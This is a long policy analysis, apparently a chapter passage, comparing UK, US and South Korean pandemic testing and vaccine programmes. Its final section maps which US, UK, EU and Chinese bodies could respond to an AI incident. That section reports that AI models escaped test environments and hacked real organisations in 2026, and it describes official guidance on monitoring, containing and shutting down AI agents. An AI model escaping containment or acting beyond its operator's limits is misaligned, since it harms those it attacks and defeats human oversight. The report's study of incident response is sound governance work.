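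The halt left policymakers with limited data on transmission and symptoms while the virus was spreading rapidly, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the Inquiry's testing report. Like American officials in February, they lost track of much of the epidemic when a few days mattered most, although the British had a test that worked.

### Why testing did not expand

Responsibility for testing was split. PHE ran specialist public health laboratories, hospitals ran their own, and the health department only oversaw PHE and the body in charge of the NHS. Universities and private companies also had machines and staff, but nobody had a plan to use them. According to Hits Radio's summary, the Inquiry blamed a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity for the halt in community testing.

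The UK also had a small diagnostics industry, so it had to either expand that industry or import tests. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that building laboratories takes time, as does buying tests abroad when every country wants them.

Those constraints explain why the UK could not have run 100,000 tests a day in early March, but not why it began its large expansion so late. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the prime minister in May 2020 that capacity had driven the testing strategy when it should have been the other way round. Hancock blamed the planning. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in May 2025 that the prevailing doctrine, which most Western countries and WHO shared, was about coping with a pandemic, not stopping one. As a result, he said, PHE advised him that the country should not need to test or trace contacts at scale, and should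 not try to.

The UK probably stopped community testing in March 2020 for two reasons. Officials had too little capacity and had to ration tests, and the influenza plan had already led them to expect to stop community testing once the virus was widespread. Jenny Harries, then England's deputy chief medical officer, gave the second reason when she defended the halt on 26 March. American planners, who had also assumed influenza, had made no plan for diagnostic tests either.

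The large expansion began in late March and early April, when the government set up a National Testing Programme that drew on universities, the NHS and private companies. Hancock set a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of April and announced 122,347 on the last day. About 40,000 of those were kits posted out but not yet returned. Without them the total was about 82,000, still more than seven times the capacity of late March. Testing grew this much within weeks once ministers took charge and paid for it, which suggests that a similar order in early February would have made a real difference by mid-March.

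### The case that PHE was not to blame

PHE's defenders can cite the same expansion as evidence. PHE was an agency of the health department, and ministers set its duties and budget. Nobody had asked it to run a mass testing service, and its core funding had shrunk in real terms since 2013. The department also owned the 2011 strategy, so if PHE gave Hancock bad advice, that advice followed from his own department's plan. Hancock also has a personal interest in the argument, since he was the minister who abolished PHE.

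The Inquiry's findings on decision-making mostly support this defence. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the four UK governments' responses as often "too little, too late". *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's findings that Hancock falsely assured the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office that his department could cope, and that Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, failed to correct him. Ministers who believe a department is coping have less reason to give it more money or people.

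The timing of the lockdown was also a political decision. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, modelling suggests that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. More testing might not have prompted ministers to act sooner. In the autumn of 2020 the UK had stronger testing and surveillance, better data and ample warning of a second wave, but the governments still acted late, a failure Hallett called "inexcusable".

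PHE bears some responsibility. It had the country's best knowledge of how to test for new viruses and had run the exercise that called for a plan to scale up. It should therefore have told ministers in January, clearly and in writing, how few tests it could run and how soon it would need more. The Inquiry's broader criticism of advisers who did not question the plan also applies to PHE.

### Replacing the agency in mid-pandemic

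The government began working around PHE before abolishing it. In May 2020 it launched NHS Test and Trace, which ran testing and contact tracing in England from inside the health department. On 18 August, Hancock announced that he would merge PHE's health protection work with Test and Trace and a new centre for analysing outbreak data. The merged body, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), legally came into existence in April 2021 and took over fully that October, when PHE closed. Hancock argued that one organisation should have both the scientific expertise and the capacity to respond at scale, citing Germany's Robert Koch Institute as a model.

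The diagnosis was sound, because PHE had the scientific expertise but almost no capacity to work at the scale required. The reorganisation did not supply that capacity. The government said it could run about half a million tests a day by the end of October 2020, five months before UKHSA existed. For the more than 13 months between the merger's announcement and its completion, staff fought the epidemic without knowing what their next jobs would be. Richard Murray, who ran the King's Fund, a health think tank, complained that the government had found PHE guilty without a trial.

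Nobody has measured how much the change distracted staff. The new agency did have trouble with basic administration. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, could not give an opinion on UKHSA's first annual accounts because the agency could not supply enough evidence. Its first chief executive, Jenny Harries, had defended the end of community testing. Her appointment kept experience in the organisation, but it also shows that renaming an agency does little to change who makes the decisions.

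As part of the merger, the government also moved PHE's work on smoking, obesity and other long-term health problems to a separate office in the health department, so UKHSA can concentrate on infectious disease and other threats. But if it needs epidemiologists from those programmes in an emergency, as CDC does, it has to borrow them from another organisation.

Much of the testing capacity has gone as well. The programme cost £15.7 billion in the 2021–22 financial year, far more than any government would pay outside a pandemic. UKHSA's large laboratory in Leamington Spa opened in 2021 and stopped testing less than two years later. One witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the diagnostic infrastructure was "dismantled" and the industry was once again small and poorly funded. It made sense to close most of the laboratories, but keeping contracts, trained staff and a tested plan for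 reopening them would be a cheaper form of insurance than keeping them open.

### The Inquiry's proposals and progress by 2026

Hallett made ten recommendations in her first report. Six bear most directly on the failures described here.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| One Cabinet-level committee and one group of senior officials in each government | Structures that Hallett called "labyrinthine" |
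| The Cabinet Office leads on emergencies that affect the whole of society | The health department led on pandemics, although their effects reached every department |
| One UK-wide strategy, revised at least every three years | The only pandemic strategy was nine years old in 2020 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months | The Cygnus report stayed unpublished for more than three years |
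| Outside "red teams" to challenge plans | Groupthink among advisers |
| An independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it | Nobody outside government routinely checked whether officials had acted on lessons |

She gave the governments six months to respond, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, and published an update on their replies in January 2025. The UK government promised a national pandemic exercise in its reply but did not set up the independent body. It ran the exercise, called Pegasus, that autumn, nine years after Cygnus. The scenario involved a new enterovirus instead of influenza and began when the disease first emerged, so ministers and officials had to make decisions about containment. This corrected the main flaw in Cygnus's design. It is too early to tell whether the government will implement more of the lessons from Pegasus than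 it did after Cygnus, when it implemented eight of 22.

The Inquiry published its report on testing on 19 November 2026. Its scope includes how to preserve infrastructure and research between pandemics, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Hallett made nine recommendations, including a single UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation, plans for local support, and reliable financial help for people who have to isolate. The financial help matters because testing slows an epidemic only if people who test positive can afford to stay at home.

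ADPH welcomed the single system but asked for roles agreed in advance, more money for local areas, and health data down to postcode level for local teams. The data request points to a weakness in the proposal. Local directors said they had struggled to get real-time data during the pandemic, and a national system that keeps its data at the centre would repeat the problem American states had with HHS Protect.

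It is too early to judge the government's response to the testing report. The Cabinet Office publishes an online dashboard of progress on the earlier reports, last updated on 27 November, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). Bereaved families have launched their own tracker of the government's response to every recommendation, as Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* explains. Hallett also intends to monitor progress, but only until the Inquiry ends, and its final reports are due in the first half of 2027. GAO, by contrast, can keep asking HHS about the same recommendation for years. Without the independent body that Hallett proposed, monitoring will fall largely to Parliament, the National Audit Office and the families.

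## Two responses that went faster

South Korea's testing in early 2020 and the American vaccine programme later that year both moved much faster than the responses described so far. If the explanations for those failures are right, these two responses should differ from the slower ones in the relevant ways. They also allow a comparison between a permanent agency, which ran the Korean testing, and a temporary organisation, Operation Warp Speed, which the US government created to produce the vaccines.

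### What South Korea changed after 2015

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from Bahrain with MERS and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected it. The virus spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people, more than anywhere else outside the Middle East, and killing 38. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes 153 of the infections to just five patients. A lack of tests worsened the outbreak because sick people went from hospital to hospital seeking a diagnosis, according to ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind*.

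The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) ran every test itself until 30 May, 11 days after the first reported case. Regional government laboratories then joined, and private laboratories and hospitals followed in early June. They had no approved test to use, so officials first had to work out which products sold for research were accurate enough for patients. This account comes from *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, by Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who work for the agency, now called KDCA.

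The government and the National Assembly changed a good deal in the next year or so.

| Problem in 2015 | Change |
|---|---|
| No approved test for private laboratories to use | An emergency authorisation route for test kits |
| Private laboratories joined late | A standing forum of officials and private experts; accreditation for infectious disease laboratories |
| Investigators started late and stopped too early, according to national auditors | An operations centre staffed day and night by full-time epidemiologists |
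| Nobody knew which hospitals were safe | A legal provision for disclosing information in an outbreak |

The government also raised its infectious disease budget from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020). About half of that went to research and development, including test kits.

South Korea copied the idea of emergency authorisation from the United States after medical experts called for it at a meeting in July 2015. The Korean version also needs two agencies. KCDC asks for an authorisation and the food and drug ministry grants it. So the number of agencies involved in sign-off can't explain why South Korea was faster.

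When WHO declared the Zika virus an international emergency in 2016, KCDC needed about 60 days to get test kits authorised and private laboratories ready. The delay did little harm because South Korea had only 14 Zika cases between March and October that year. In 2020 the same steps took ten days for COVID-19, because officials reused the procedures they had written for Zika and both tests relied on PCR. If they had needed 60 days again, private laboratories would have started testing in late March, about a month after the country's first wave peaked.

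### Ten days in early 2020

On 17 December 2019 about two dozen Korean infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family caught pneumonia on a trip to China, where an unidentified disease had appeared. PreventionWeb's *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* describes the drill from a government document that Reuters had seen. The scenario resembled COVID-19 by luck, but because the drill began with the first few patients, the specialists had to decide how to identify an unknown disease. Crimson Contagion and Exercise Cygnus both began about seven weeks into an influenza pandemic.

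KCDC had a testing method by 4 January and began testing suspected cases on 9 January. China had not yet published the virus's genetic sequence, so the method must have been broad. In *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, Kim, Kang and colleagues credit a procedure that the agency had already prepared for respiratory outbreaks of unknown cause.

After South Korea's second case, on 24 January, KCDC passed its testing method to regional laboratories, which together could test up to 2,000 people a day. On 27 January, with four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies away from their lunar new year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked for a test immediately and promised quick approval. This account comes from a Reuters report published in Dawn as *How South Korea trounced US in race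 to test people for coronavirus* (2020).

The table compares what happened next with events in the United States.

| Step | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| Agency publishes its test method | 29 January | 24 January |
| First emergency authorisation of a test | 4 February, to a company | 4 February, to CDC |
| Hospital and private laboratories can test | 7 February | 29 February |
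| Second test authorised | 12 February | 29 February |
| First company's kit authorised | 4 February | Mid-March |

Until 4 February, South Korea and the United States were level on testing. CDC had published its method first, and American officials had been talking to outside laboratories since January. South Korea pulled ahead over the next three weeks because it had authorised a commercial kit and was already training laboratories to use it, while the United States had authorised only CDC's faulty kit.

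CDC's decision to design its own test instead of using one that WHO had approved seems a poor explanation of the gap, though ProPublica saw it as a critical misstep. CDC's design worked once laboratories dropped the N3 component, and Park and colleagues write that Korean companies developed their kits with KCDC's own method as a reference. The United States, however, lacked other suppliers when CDC's kit failed.

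### Fast approval with a check

The FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, defended his agency's caution by arguing that wildly inaccurate tests would be worse than none. KCDC also worried about accuracy but found a quicker way to check it. Officials first screened each company's documents. KCDC and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine then compared the remaining kits with KCDC's own test, and KCDC requested authorisation only for those that performed at least as well. At first only one kit, from Kogene Biotech, worked.

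The laboratories also had to qualify by having staff take a training course and then pass a proficiency test, and 47 medical institutions had done so by 7 February. Officials checked early results by having laboratories retest patient samples that the government had already tested.

FDA's policy of 29 February let laboratories start testing before any review, and FDA later found problems in most of the first applications. South Korea required a review before use but finished it within about a week, because a government laboratory did the comparison itself instead of waiting for each developer to assemble the evidence. That approach might not have worked on the American scale, since South Korea had authorised only five test makers by mid-March and FDA was about to receive more than 100 requests a month. But it would have been practical for the first few requests.

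South Korea could run more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of February and as many as 20,000 by early March, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. Caixin Global's *Why South Korea Is Winning Its Covid-19 Fight* (2020) put the average later in March at 12,000 a day. In the United States, only 12 laboratories could test for the virus until the last week of February, and 31 public health laboratories could by February 29, Fortune (2020) reported.

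| Date (2020) | People tested, South Korea | People tested, United States | South Korea's lead per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 35,000 | 425 | About 530 times |
| 17–18 March | 290,000 | 60,000 | About 31 times |
| 20 March | 300,000 | 170,000 | About 11 times |

The counts come from a congressional hearing and news reports and may not all cover the same laboratories, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, the lead shrank quickly after the FDA let other laboratories and companies take part. The United States had plenty of laboratories but had been slow to use them.

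South Korea needed its extra capacity almost at once. On 18 February it found a case linked to a church in Daegu, and two days later it began testing about 9,000 of the church's members. Another 31 medical institutions joined the network as demand rose.

Counting from the first case, South Korea expanded testing no faster in 2020 than in 2015. Private laboratories joined 18 days after the first case of COVID-19, compared with 15 days after the first report of MERS. But in 2015 they joined after the virus had spread through several hospitals, while in 2020 officials decided to include them when they knew of four patients. Park and colleagues conclude that a country expecting a crisis should expand testing without waiting for case numbers to justify it. Following that advice leads to false alarms, and the Zika effort could be called one, but that effort gave the agency the practice it used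 in 2020.

### Other reasons South Korea did well

South Korea's daily cases fell from a peak of 909 to 93 by 18 March, but testing was not the only reason. The government could use phone records, card payments and other private data to trace where infected people had been. It published their movements without their names, including their cinema seats. Gye Cheol Kwon, the chairman of the laboratory medicine society, called this a "double edged sword" because it made people anxious about where they could safely go. Many countries would not accept these measures, and a country that tested as much without tracing contacts would probably have had less success.

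The public also remembered MERS. In a 2020 poll, people reported following health advice more closely than they had in 2015, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. South Korea had among the most hospital beds per person of any rich country, and it had added isolation wards after 2015. Its first large outbreak was also unusually concentrated, so officials knew where to look for cases. Daegu accounted for about three-quarters of the country's infections, and about 40 per cent of the church members tested there were positive.

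It also had companies that could make the kits. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the response would have taken much longer if the country had needed to import them, as the UK largely did. This advantage came partly from years of government subsidies to the industry, a policy that another country could not copy in a few weeks.

South Korea was slow to authorise vaccines, which makes it a better test of the explanations than a country that did everything quickly would be. Its emergency authorisation route covered only medical devices, because it had grown out of a crisis over diagnosis. Kim argues that the American law had the opposite bias. Congress passed it after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to get drugs and vaccines to people quickly, and in 2020 it worked well for vaccines and badly for tests.

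Kim's argument is persuasive for vaccines in South Korea, where officials had no emergency power to authorise them, but weaker for American tests. The FDA used its emergency power to authorise a test on the same day as South Korea did, and had used it for tests in earlier emergencies. American officials had the power they needed but had not planned to bring companies in early.

### How Operation Warp Speed worked

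The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense. It aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

At Operation Warp Speed, Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, was the chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. According to *Maintaining Warp Speed*, a named leader under them managed each vaccine and could approve its next stage and release the money for it. Nobody on CDC's test kit project had both scientific judgement and control over staff and money.

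Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years, partly because a company waits for the result of each stage before paying for the next. Warp Speed changed the order of the work in several ways:

- It backed six vaccines that used different technologies, so that one failure would not sink the programme.
- Companies overlapped the phases of their clinical trials and ran some animal studies at the same time.
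- Companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, in some cases with the government bearing the cost if the vaccine failed.
- The government ordered doses before FDA had authorised them. It agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, which puts the programme's total orders at $29.2 billion.

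Most of the added risk was financial. GAO found that every company still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large trials. The two vaccines FDA authorised in December 2020 were each about 95 per cent effective.

The Defense Department contributed people who were used to handling large contracts and deliveries. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other customers' orders. They also arranged for 16 military staff to work as quality inspectors at two plants that could not hire enough inspectors.

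Americans received the first doses on 14 December, seven months after the announcement. By the end of January 2021, 63.7 million doses had been released, well short of the target. Companies were waiting four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, and money alone could not fix these delays.

### Whether a new body made the difference

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that Warp Speed's breakthrough was organisational. The vaccine technologies existed before 2020, but companies had no reason to build factories for a product that might fail until the government took on the risk and guaranteed a buyer. In *Maintaining Warp Speed*, vaccine developers say they preferred the programme's central leadership to PHEMCE, the standing group of agencies. Companies that had just received billions of dollars had reason to praise the programme, but PHEMCE did have a poor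 record. It was responsible for reviewing the stockpile's contents, and it did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

But much of the work had started before Warp Speed existed. The first clinical trials began in March 2020. In April NIH, the main US funder of medical research, set up a partnership with companies to choose promising vaccines and drugs. The network that ran the large vaccine trials also dates from April and expanded quickly by using existing resources, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. BARDA helped one company find another manufacturer. Since 2018, the Defense Department's research agency had been funding work on producing treatments within 60 days of isolating a new virus, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*.

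No new body could have created these things in seven months. The standing agencies had no office that could commit billions of dollars to unproven products and give them priority over other orders. Warp Speed supplied that power, and much of its advantage was money. Its $13 billion was more than 15 times the stockpile's largest regular budget in a decade. Nobody knows what BARDA would have achieved with the same sum and the same backing from the White House.

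A change of leadership can also do harm. When the White House put FEMA in charge of the wider pandemic response in March 2020, the change disrupted the stockpile's links with the states. Warp Speed avoided much of this disruption because it coordinated agencies that kept doing their own jobs.

### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's experience was similar. In April 2020 the government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in the business department, with staff from the civil service, companies and universities. Kate Bingham became its chair in May. A panel of four ministers made all the main spending decisions, according to the government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023).

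The taskforce estimated that any one vaccine had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective, so it looked at about 200 candidates and signed deals for seven. If each has a probability p of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of n vaccines works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With seven vaccines, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance, and 52 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. Even at 10 per cent, the taskforce would have needed 22 vaccines for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The UK regulator had approved six of the seven by September 2022. The taskforce may have chosen well, but the estimates were probably too pessimistic, and the results were not independent, since all the vaccines targeted the same virus. Ordering several vaccines was still right given what anyone knew in 2020. It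 also meant ordering 367 million doses, more than five for every person in the country, and the UK later cancelled some orders and gave away more than 80 million doses.

The UK set up a taskforce for drugs as well. In its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one group said that the drugs programme was slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results than the vaccine programme, which had received the highest priority, independence and funding. The group represented people whom vaccines could not protect, so it had reason to stress the contrast. But if it is even partly right, a body's newness matters less than its powers and budget. Britain's greatest success with drugs came from the RECOVERY clinical trial, which showed that dexamethasone, a cheap existing medicine, reduced deaths. The drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

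In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, published in April 2026, Hallett attributes the vaccines' success to decades of research, existing scientific networks, the temporary taskforces and the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail.

### What the fast responses had in common

The clearest similarity between the two responses is that both used several suppliers. The Korean government invited more than 20 companies and at first had only one kit that worked. If it had picked a single company in January, it would probably have picked the wrong one. The United States had only one test in February 2020, and that test failed. Of Warp Speed's six vaccines, the FDA had authorised only two by the end of January 2021, but two were enough to start vaccinating.

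Each response also had someone who could make decisions and pay for them. KCDC chose the kits and laboratories in South Korea, and the two taskforces had their own budgets. Warp Speed answered to two departments, so a single boss does not seem essential. In the United States and the UK, by contrast, responsibility for testing was split among organisations that could each delay the work but could not order the others to expand it.

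Legal authority mattered but was not enough. The Korean delay on vaccines suggests how much time a country can lose without it, and the American failure on tests shows that a country can have it and still not use it well.

Recent practice probably matters most when time is short. CDC had practised making test kits alone, while KCDC had practised bringing in companies, and in 2020 KCDC had about four weeks between the first case and the Daegu outbreak. The vaccine taskforces had no comparable rehearsal, but they had months and enough money to correct mistakes. Three successes and a handful of failures are too few to establish any of this firmly, especially as the successes differed in many other ways.

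### After the emergency

The two taskforces moved quickly but left little that lasted. The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, and by the end of that year management had moved from the Defense Department to HHS. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the programme for being temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19. In Domestic Preparedness, the emergency planner Thomas Russo argues that Congress should write a structure for pandemic response into law so that each president does not have to invent one. A Senate committee had made much the same complaint in June 2020, less than a month after Warp Speed began.

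Britain closed its taskforce in September 2022 and moved vaccine supply to UKHSA. LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) criticises civil servants for then running the work in a more insular way, and the government for selling off a vaccine manufacturing centre it had paid for. Ministers meanwhile copied the taskforce model for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. Hallett wants a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations, and wants pandemic plans to provide for setting up new taskforces quickly. This would keep the expertise in place between emergencies without the cost of a full taskforce.

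South Korea has added to its standing arrangements instead. The agency has formed a joint group with private experts to evaluate new testing methods before an emergency. It also plans to name private laboratories in advance, train their staff and give them priority when a new disease arrives. But when mpox reached South Korea, the agency expected demand for tests to stay small and kept the work in government laboratories.

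## The government bodies that would respond to an AI incident

South Korea's disease control agency and the two vaccine taskforces had leaders who could make decisions and fund them. Almost nobody in government could do both in an AI incident, an event in which the development, behaviour or use of an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Most public bodies with expert knowledge of AI can't give orders to a company, and the bodies that can give orders in an emergency have little experience of AI. The company that runs the system will usually know most about the problem and have the quickest way to switch the system off.

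Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at these companies think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. If they are right, a government that learns of incidents only from the companies will miss most of them.

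### The American agencies

Three federal bodies would do most of the work of responding to an AI incident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Its AI centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Federal agencies adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, cites the order.

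NIST (2025) described its Center for AI Standards and Innovation as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus, which did not include emergency response: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre's work could still help officials assess a threat. In November, for example, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

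The centre that replaced the AI Safety Institute is small. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million. That figure, taken from a grants website, is shaky because the article lists the institute and the centre separately. The centre also lacks a secure legal footing. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write it into law by requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish it within 60 days. Until Congress passes something similar, a secretary can rename, shrink or close it.

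The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run essential services such as power and water. It has a budget of about $3 billion a year and can order civilian agencies to act at once. On 13 December 2020, the day the hack of the software company SolarWinds became public, CISA told them to disconnect the affected software and report back by noon the next day. It can't give AI companies such orders. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) describes a November 2026 memo in which the agency's acting chief told senior leaders to consider a new set of priorities in every decision.

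The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It runs the Super Intelligence Security Center, and its staff numbers and budget are classified. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA's director the main role in judging new models. Officials use a classified method to test how good a model is at hacking, and the director decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

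Officials could learn from this arrangement that a model is dangerous before the public can use it. It is less useful for detecting incidents, because models can escape during training and internal testing, before the 30 days begin. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, which helps explain the emphasis on cybersecurity.

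The order also gives NIST a smaller role than NSA. The agencies designing the tests must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. But before deciding that a model is covered, NSA's director consults officials including CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, and the order does not list NIST among them. That month a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the NIST centre as national security concerns grew. NSA has more money and more experience of secret work. But if NSA classifies a finding, it may never reach the hospitals and companies that need a warning, and outsiders can't check it.

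### Who could order an American company to act

No federal law specifically assigns any official to order a developer to stop an AI system that is causing harm. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecution comes after the damage, and a developer that never intended its model to hack anyone has probably not committed that crime.

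The White House has created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. President Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

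The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day window, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers, put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to report incidents, and did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton is also overseeing an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding".

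Officials can pressure companies. Michael has said he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. The threat may persuade a company to share information or be more careful. But export controls are a poor emergency power, because banning the sale of a model abroad does not shut down a copy already running in the United States.

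A determined president could probably still get a company to stop a dangerous system within hours, because few chief executives would refuse such a request during an obvious disaster. It would be harder if the company thought the problem was minor and officials were unsure. Someone would then have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to override the company, and neither the task force nor the three agencies have clear legal grounds to do so.

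### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, the day after the task force's first meeting, NIST's centre, NSA's centre and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that can act on their own to reach a goal.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
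| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitoring |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; contain the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

The technical safeguards limit what an agent can reach, monitor what it does and allow it to be stopped quickly. The organisational advice, which resembles the lessons of the pandemic reviews, is that developers should set criteria for recognising an incident, run drills, bring in independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report problems. According to Johnson, the agencies also want company executives to hear the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

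The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby breaches limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. NSA's press release describes control incidents more narrowly, as involving actions with "real-world impacts" (NSA (2026)), so a company that relied on the release might not count an escape that it caught inside its own network.

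An action doesn't count as a control incident if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The distinction makes sense for research, because the two problems need different remedies, but it is awkward in an emergency, when nobody may know yet whether an attacker was involved. CDC and FDA similarly lost time in February 2020 over whether the fault in the test kit came from its design or its manufacture. A company could avoid such a delay by reporting an AI incident first and classifying it later.

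*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with all three agencies. The law does not require companies to use them. The agencies also advise each company to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could rate the same event very differently. The separate reporting system that Michael is designing will cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. A company could therefore have four places to report a fast-moving problem.

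### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, perhaps eight times the reported budget of the NIST centre. The institute studies what advanced models can do and tests them before and after release. It can't order a company to do anything, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with the companies.

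British ministers have broader powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security and existing laws are not enough. The regulations can prohibit activities or requisition property, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19. The power might work against a laboratory or data centre in Britain, but most companies that build the most capable models run them largely from the United States.

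The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers over these companies. It opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

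But the AI Office is a regulator, and its procedures were not written for an emergency that unfolds in hours. It would normally ask for information and evaluate the model before the Commission ordered a recall. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. An accident involving an unreleased model in California might fall outside it, even if the consequences reached Europe.

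China has not created a separate emergency agency for AI. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI alongside older risks such as epidemics and cyber attacks, and officials would respond to all of them through the same general system. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, ranks most kinds of emergency by four levels of severity. Local governments handle the smaller ones, and the State Council, China's cabinet, leads the response to the largest. Officials can suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can also order a company to suspend a public AI service.

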